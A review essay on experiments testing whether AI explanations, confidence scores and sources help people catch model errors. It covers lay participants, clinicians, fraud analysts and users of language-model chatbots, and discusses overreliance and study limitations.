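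If the hypothesis is right, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. But a developer who wants to repair the model needs a faithful explanation, because a valid path doesn't help them find a fault in how the model works.

The hypothesis suggests that explanations will do little to improve lending decisions. Two applicants with identical files can receive the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults, so no explanation of the file can prove the recommendation right. Feature weights can usually do no more than expose a serious flaw, such as a model diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

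### When checking is worth the effort

People may ignore an explanation even when they could check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to use and the stakes are high.

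They tested this with 731 online participants in five studies. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard), each with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Participants in pilot tests were about as accurate on their own, at 83.5%. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right…"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

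The table shows how much each change reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, and an interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path to the suggestion | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted path to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
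| Adding a highlighted path to the suggestion | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Paying $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If the scale is log-odds, the 1.74 for hard mazes means that a person who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find one. Written directions gave no clear benefit over the suggestion alone at any difficulty. They contain the same path as the highlighting, so an explanation that people can check may still fail if checking is tedious.

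In a small exploratory study using hard mazes, the path to the suggested exit turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice when its error is obvious, but if software can detect the illegal move, its developers have no reason to let it recommend that exit.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the maze with an explanation started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find where people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. A hundred credits were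 worth at most ten cents, so this is evidence about small efforts and small rewards.

Mazes are also a favourable case because they have a definite answer and the researchers made every explanation accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, where highlighting marked the model's answer, but they stopped two studies early because they saw no large effect. Many participants had skimmed the passages for keywords, so the task may have been too easy for highlighting to save much work. That fits the effort account, but the researchers arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results.

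### Persuasion and thinking first

People might also follow explained advice because having any explanation makes a model seem competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. But if the presence of an explanation were enough, the tedious written directions should have increased overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found no increase.

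In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied how people react when a model disagrees with them. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's suggestion and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw how important each feature was, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

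Participants improved from 65.5% correct to 72.3%, about the same as the model's 73%. They often paid little attention to the explanations, spending less than five seconds on the suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested missed it. All of them had already answered correctly and the model agreed, so they had little reason to read further and weren't necessarily careless. Across the study, people took about half as long to give their final answer when the model agreed with them.

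When the model disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the model was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text therefore hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched less often, 51.1% of the time when the model was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

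These comparisons are exploratory. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different model, so people could have switched more often because of that model's suggestions and not only because of the format.

If people accept explanations too readily, one remedy is to make them think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that asked people for their own answer first. Designs of this kind can also make people wait before the explanation appears. Spillner and colleagues report that the three designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people also followed correct advice less often, and that they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

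Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. In a task with two options, let Δa be the fall in the share of correct advice that people follow, and Δb the fall in the share of wrong advice that they follow. If the model's accuracy is p, final accuracy rises only when

(1 − p)Δb > pΔa.

For the bank's model, p is 0.8, so Δb must be more than four times Δa. If thinking first makes the officer reject another 5% of the correct recommendations, it must also make him reject more than another 20% of the wrong ones to improve his decisions overall. The required ratio is higher for a more accurate model.

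The benefit may also depend on a person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Fok and Weld cite the 2021 experiment for this point. In the maze research, however, need for cognition did not clearly change the effect of explanations on hard mazes. An unplanned analysis of medium mazes suggested that the highlighted path made less difference to people who scored high on it.

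Thinking first can also make people stick to their own answers. In the student task, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. This could protect them from bad advice or stop them from accepting good advice, and the researchers didn't separate these two effects.

### What people already know

A person needs a reason to think advice is wrong in order to reject it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions, and traced where those reasons came from. Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Most had experience with machine learning.

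Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME feature weights. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, with both the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16. Adding up their counts for the two tasks gives these results:

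| | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, feature weights | 95 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model right, similar cases | 88 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model wrong, feature weights | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Model wrong, similar cases | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

Overall, people scored 71.2% when shown similar cases and 62.5%, the same as the model, when shown feature weights. They did equally well with either explanation when the model was right. The difference came entirely from wrong advice, where feature weights were associated with losing about half of the right answers.

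Participants overrode the model for three main reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and so ignored the model's prediction. Others disagreed with how the model had used a feature, or noticed one it had missed. Still others saw signs that the model was unreliable, and similar cases often provided a very clear sign. Whenever the model had been wrong about both similar cases, its current prediction was also wrong, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 cases. When its current prediction was wrong but it had been right about at least one similar case, they gave the right answer in only 14 of 55 cases.

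Feature weights gave no comparable warning. They also distracted people from the case itself, especially when shown as coloured words in a biography. Several people who had been right on their own deferred to the model, saying their intuition was weak. Others rejected correct advice because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that similar cases are better than the prediction alone. The results also depend on which cases were selected. If people had kept the same success rates with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would have scored about 79% with similar cases, slightly below the model. They would still have done better than with feature weights, but without complementary performance.

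These results don't fit the strict form of the verifiability hypothesis. Examples of two people with similar jobs can't prove what a third person earns, but they can show that the model does badly on people like her, which is a reason to look more closely. This may also explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature weights. It used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the model make mistakes on similar cases.

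People didn't reliably prefer the type of explanation that helped them more. Eleven people preferred feature weights, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with similar cases.

### Learning over repeated decisions

A person who uses a model every day could learn where it fails. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow, and they override it there without needing an explanation of each photograph. Most experiments give people little chance to learn this way. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' analysis had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right.

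Berger and colleagues found that explanations tended to go with better results when people received feedback, but this is only a correlation. Of the ten studies with feedback, only three examined how people's use of the model changed over time. The rest reported averages that could hide any improvement. Berger and colleagues also looked at individual decisions in three studies where the data were available. People learned to agree more with a model that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals about when to agree.

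People can learn to agree with a better model without learning to catch its mistakes. To show that explanations teach people to catch mistakes, researchers would need to assign feedback and explanations at random and compare how often each group rejects wrong advice early and late in the experiment. The feedback would also need to arrive as slowly as it does in the job being studied.

Explanations may also teach people about the task itself, so that they need the model less. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues on predicting blood alcohol levels. People who had trained with counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of new questions right, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The gain is small, and the correct answers came from a known formula, whereas a loan officer would be learning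 from a model that is sometimes wrong and could pick up its mistakes.

### Confidence scores as a cheaper aid

If similar cases are useful mainly because they show that the model may be wrong, the model's confidence score might show this more simply. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct.

Suppose the bank's model is 95% confident on 60 applications and 57.5% confident on another 40, and both scores are accurate. Alone, it gets 57 + 23 = 80 right. An officer who is right 75% of the time could accept the confident recommendations and decide the other 40 himself. Together they would get 57 + 30 = 87 right, without any explanation. This works only if the officer is more accurate than the model on those 40. If they are just as hard for him, the score still identifies the recommendations most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't help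 him correct them.

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested the effects of showing a model's confidence and explanations in a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes. Fok and Weld list the experiment's feature-weight explanations among those that neither let people check the model's answer nor produced complementary performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite it as a study in which explanations had no significant effect on trust. Bansal's experiments similarly found no added benefit from explanations when people could already see the model's confidence.

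Chen and colleagues point out that confidence scores can be badly calibrated. A model that learned to rely on the form number may be highly confident about an applicant because of that number. The officer can't discover this from a score of 95%, but he might from an explanation that lists the form number first. He would still have to recognise that relying on the form number is a fault, and even then he would know only that the recommendation had a bad basis, not whether the applicant will repay.

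## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals?

Most participants in the experiments on AI advice were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. Doctors and fraud analysts have the knowledge to check a model's recommendation, and they have a reason to check it because they have to answer for mistakes. They might therefore get more out of an explanation than volunteers do.

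To test whether explanations help professionals, a study has to compare them with the model's predictions alone, and some studies leave this comparison out. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study in which five anaesthetists looked for patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with only their own knowledge. But nobody tested the predictions without the explanations, so SHAP may have contributed nothing.

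### Diagnosing from images

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that tells melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Its explanations named the features the model had detected in dermatologists' own terms, such as black dots near the edge, and outlined them on the photograph. The 116 participating clinicians made diagnoses alone, then with the model's diagnosis, then with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

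*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment with the same three stages. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, and the explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
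| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles, so a doctor can't score well by calling everything harmless. In both experiments, the advice brought a statistically significant gain of five or six percentage points. The explanations added less than one point, which could easily be chance. The explanations also came last, so any improvement from practice would have made them look more helpful than they were. When a heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

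The melanoma explanations had a much clearer effect on attitudes. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher with explanations than with advice alone, and their trust in the model was about 18% higher. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, though this increase could be due to chance. In the last stage, the clinicians could see how certain the model was, but they trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95.

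More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In a breast-cancer study in the review, 28 clinicians were less accurate when the AI's advice included maps of the tumour's location than when they got the simplest form of advice. They also found the detailed versions harder to understand.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the usual order and showed the heatmap before the model's diagnosis. In their study, 40 radiographers and 54 students looked for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. On X-rays that contained an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy by between four and eight percentage points, depending on how the researchers averaged the results. Accuracy rose above its starting level once participants saw the diagnosis and the model's percentage confidence.

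This evidence is limited to heatmaps from a poor model. The researchers deliberately used one that did well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. In addition, over 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

### More promising kinds of explanation

Ud Din and colleagues found better results for explanations that let doctors compare cases or evidence. In one study, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases, and specialists benefited most. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. These results fit the earlier experiment, in which seeing similar cases helped people notice the model's mistakes.

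Explanations in terms of medical concepts also look promising. Ten radiologists who read prostate MRI scans found attribution maps inaccurate and hard to interpret, and the maps didn't help them detect more tumours. In a different study, seven radiologists scored the same kind of scan more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. The two studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

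All of these groups were small. The review's largest experiment on counterfactual explanations had 118 participants, who trusted the counterfactual explanations more and found them more satisfying than those from LIME or another attribution method. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust and satisfaction don't show that explanations improve diagnosis.

The review's overall count makes explanations look more helpful than the evidence suggests. Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, it lists 23 as positive. One is the neurosurgeon study, which it credits with an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from the advice rather than the explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias.

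### Choosing a dose

Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses because doctors often disagree about the best option. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which there is no agreed best dose of fluids or drugs. They therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions rather than whether it improved them.

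In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients described on a computer screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a list of the features that had influenced it most. The table compares prescriptions made with this extra information to those made for the same patients without it. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.

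| Information added | Average shift in fluids (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's dose, with or without the feature list, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the list made no measurable difference. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. As in Bansal's experiment with volunteers, people's ratings did not reliably predict an explanation's effect.

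Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI system may be valuable for detecting patterns that doctors miss, but a doctor who has never seen such a pattern is unlikely to find it convincing.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explained a model's insulin doses with a method related to Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Three specialists checked the explanations. To deal with implausible ones, the researchers then adjusted the method to penalise any explanation that broke a medical rule, such as one that treated a rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin.

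The rules made the explanations easier for a doctor to accept, but may also have made them less faithful, because they changed the explanations without changing the model. If the model had learned to give less insulin when blood sugar rose, the corrected explanation could hide this fault from the doctor, the only person in a position to stop it.

Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, and a panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the model's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but neither adding the dose nor then adding the explanation made a significant difference by itself. Clinicians with one to three years' experience gained most. This is one of the more encouraging results for explained advice, but with only eight clinicians, the study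 can't establish how much of the gain came from the explanations.

In ten more cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones. The benefit, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for the junior clinicians. So the content of the explanations affected the clinicians, but they did not reliably disregard bad ones.

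### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Fraud analysts make hundreds of similar decisions, and the outcome is eventually known. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop. They saw the purchase details alone, the details and a model's risk score, or the details, the score and an explanation from one of three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

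The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the purchase details. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and the explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A researcher who compared only the score with and without explanations would conclude that explanations help, although removing both would give the most accurate decisions.

One possible reason is that the analysts only handle difficult cases. In this shop, software automatically approves about 82% of purchases and rejects about 3%, and analysts mostly see purchases with scores in between. Those scores are the least certain, so they give analysts little help.

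Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases, under conditions closer to the real job. In the first experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. This difference can change whether an explanation raises or lowers accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 10 more of every 100 frauds but block 5 more of every 100 honest purchases. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points if half the purchases were fraudulent, but fall by 2.75 points if 15% were.

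The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost:

regret = Σ cost of each wrong decision / Σ (1 + λ)v over all honest purchases.

Here v is the value of a purchase, and λ is the customer's likely future value to the shop, as a multiple of v. Blocking an honest purchase costs (β + δλ)v, where β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer's future business. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs αv, where α covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

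Suppose β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, λ = 2 and α = 3. Blocking an honest $100 purchase then costs $70, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Accuracy counts either error as one mistake, whether the purchase is for $10 or $1,000.

Analysts could now also pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Some of them saw random or irrelevant explanations, so the researchers could check whether any benefit came from the content or merely from having an explanation on the screen. With 500 decisions in each condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the real explanations helped more than the score alone. This doesn't prove that there is no benefit, and three analysts at one shop are a narrow sample. But the benefit found earlier did not reappear when the same people were tested under more realistic conditions.

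### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4's advice was right on 16 of every 20 questions. Depending on the condition, participants saw its answer alone or with a written reason, highlighted text, or both.

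| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with advice | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with advice, reason and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Wrong answers when the advice was wrong (advice only) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers when the advice was wrong (with reason and highlights) | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and they nearly doubled the time spent on each question. Written reasons significantly increased overreliance. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have gotten by always copying GPT-4's answer.

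The tutors were less likely than the online participants to follow wrong advice, but they were also less likely to follow right advice. With advice alone, the figures in the table imply that tutors answered correctly on about 79% of the questions where GPT-4 was right, compared with about 87% for the online participants. The tutors were more sceptical in general, not better at spotting mistakes. Without advice, they did no better than the online participants, and their average age was 22, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have mastered a task.

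Studies in medicine offer more evidence that skill helps people resist a model's errors. When the model in the radiography experiment was wrong, its heatmap and diagnosis lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students reported changing their minds after 33% of the model's diagnoses, and radiographers after 19%.

The skill probably has to be in the particular task. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between intensive-care doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed the AI's suggested doses. They also cite an experiment in which 50 general practitioners, who were not skin specialists, received wrong AI advice about a skin problem, and only 10% correctly disagreed. In a radiology experiment they mention, specialists in the task rejected poor advice much more often than other doctors, though it still misled some specialists.

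The melanoma results suggest that explanations help experienced clinicians more than less experienced ones. Clinicians who regularly discussed dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained most when explanations were added to the advice. Those who rarely practised it did best with plain advice, and their accuracy dropped most when explanations were added. The overall correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2, but the pattern makes sense because a doctor needs to know what a melanoma looks like to judge whether the outlined dots are a good reason to diagnose one.

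Explanations do not always protect skilled readers from wrong suggestions either. In an experiment mentioned by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The experimenters designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method did not cause the failure.

### From test cases to a working day

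In most of these experiments, a doctor looks at one case on a screen. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic eye-tracking experiment in a simulation suite. Intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and answered an experimenter who, playing a nurse, asked for a prescription. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, and the AI's recommendations were sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues found that the doctors did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. This is evidence against the idea that explanations work as a safety check.

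Experiments also include far more mistakes than a good model makes, because researchers need enough of them to measure overreliance. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, 35 doctors who read 25 scans each will see only about nine wrong recommendations in total. In the experiments, the advice was wrong on 20% of the tutoring questions and 43% of the radiography examinations.

People become wary when they see errors this often. Qualified radiographers' trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5 after three examinations. A doctor who has seen the model get a hundred cases right has much less reason to check the next one, so experiments may underestimate overreliance at work. But a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, which may catch mistakes that a participant in an experiment would miss.

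Studies in working hospitals are rare, and their results conflict. In one emergency department, 45 doctors saw a model's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. A study at three other centres reported significantly better diagnosis with a system that explained its advice, although this result does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

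None of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the model. Research on medical AI in general has similar gaps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 reported positive results, mostly on short-term measures such as accuracy on a set of cases. Only four of the 26 studies about treatment decisions measured patient outcomes.

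### Explanations as a reason to use the model

Some supporters accept that explanations may not improve individual decisions but argue that doctors won't use a model without them. An accurate model can't help patients if doctors ignore it, as they did in the emergency department. Strong and colleagues say doctors must trust AI before they will adopt it. In the melanoma study, explanations did raise trust, which Chanda and colleagues consider a step towards getting such systems into clinics.

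The argument holds only if the advice is good. Suppose a model's advice raises the accuracy of doctors who use it by six percentage points, about as much as in the melanoma experiment, and explanations increase the share of doctors who use it from 40% to 60%. The average gain across all doctors rises from 2.4 points to 3.6. Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model does so badly on the scanner's images that its advice lowers accuracy by six points. The same increase in use then raises the average loss from 2.4 points to 3.6.

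A hospital can find out which situation it is in by testing the advice on its own patients, and explanations don't replace that test. If the results are good, the hospital could use them to persuade its doctors. The intensive-care doctors rated evidence from randomised trials at 3.3 out of 5 for importance in deciding whether to use an AI system, and the explanations at about 2 for usefulness, though the comparison is rough because these were different questions. Explanations don't guarantee that doctors will use a model. For example, the doctors in the emergency department had heatmaps and still kept to their own diagnoses.

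## Do explanations help people judge a language model's answers?

A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, whereas a loan model outputs a score that a separate method has to explain. If someone asks ChatGPT whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it usually answers and then adds a paragraph of supporting facts. That paragraph is an argument that the answer is correct. It can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong, and it may have little to do with what led the model to that answer.

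Many users take the argument in a language model's reply for an account of how the model works. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine thought its replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers, often because a reply went step by step or cited a source. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those, people ended up agreeing with the wrong answer.

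### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online participants, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, used the same ten paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

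| Information shown | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people scored 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

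Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong, so it gives the better average if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, but with explanations they would still accept nearly two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

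Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation misled people or the verdict alone would have done so.

Kim and colleagues made that comparison in a larger, preregistered experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared the replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

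| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations or sources because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

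The best format again depends on the model's accuracy. Theta was right half the time, and people scored about 53% with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the same people used a chatbot that was right 90% of the time and followed it at the same rates, they would score about 69% with sources and 72% with explanations. Both scores are below the 90% they would get by copying all its answers.

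Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, and raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

Some experiments show a clear overall benefit. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom or what to trust, and their accuracy was 29% higher with a language model's explanations than without. Si's results show that an average like this can be misleading, because explanations that are mostly right can raise overall accuracy even if they make the remaining errors harder to catch.

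### Sources that people rarely open

A source lets a reader check an answer without relying on the model's argument. One person in Kim's first study asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The person at first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and worked out the right number.

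In the larger experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may be partly because careful people open more sources. Most people who opened a source in these cases still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

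Sources can also persuade people who don't read them. Several participants wrote that simply having links made Theta more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer. An AI search tool that attaches irrelevant links could therefore make its wrong answers more convincing.

Adding an explanation may undo some of the benefit of showing people evidence. When ChatGPT was wrong, Si's participants scored 54% with the Wikipedia paragraphs alone and 43% with the paragraphs and its explanation. The groups were small, but Kim found a similar pattern. Kim's participants agreed with wrong answers 68% of the time with sources and 77% of the time with sources and an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation so that people notice them first.

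### Contradictions, opposing arguments and hedges

Some explanations contain evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived there, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People still agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

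Contradictions also helped Si's participants reject wrong explanations. Of the reasons they gave for doing so, 41% were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. Such contradictions may become less common as models get better at writing consistent arguments for false claims.

Showing arguments for both sides forces the reader to choose between them. In Si's experiment, compared with showing a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that he was third in its supporting argument, but ranked him fifth in its opposing argument. Fifth was correct, but a reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which rank was made up.

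In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers to 40 questions each and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

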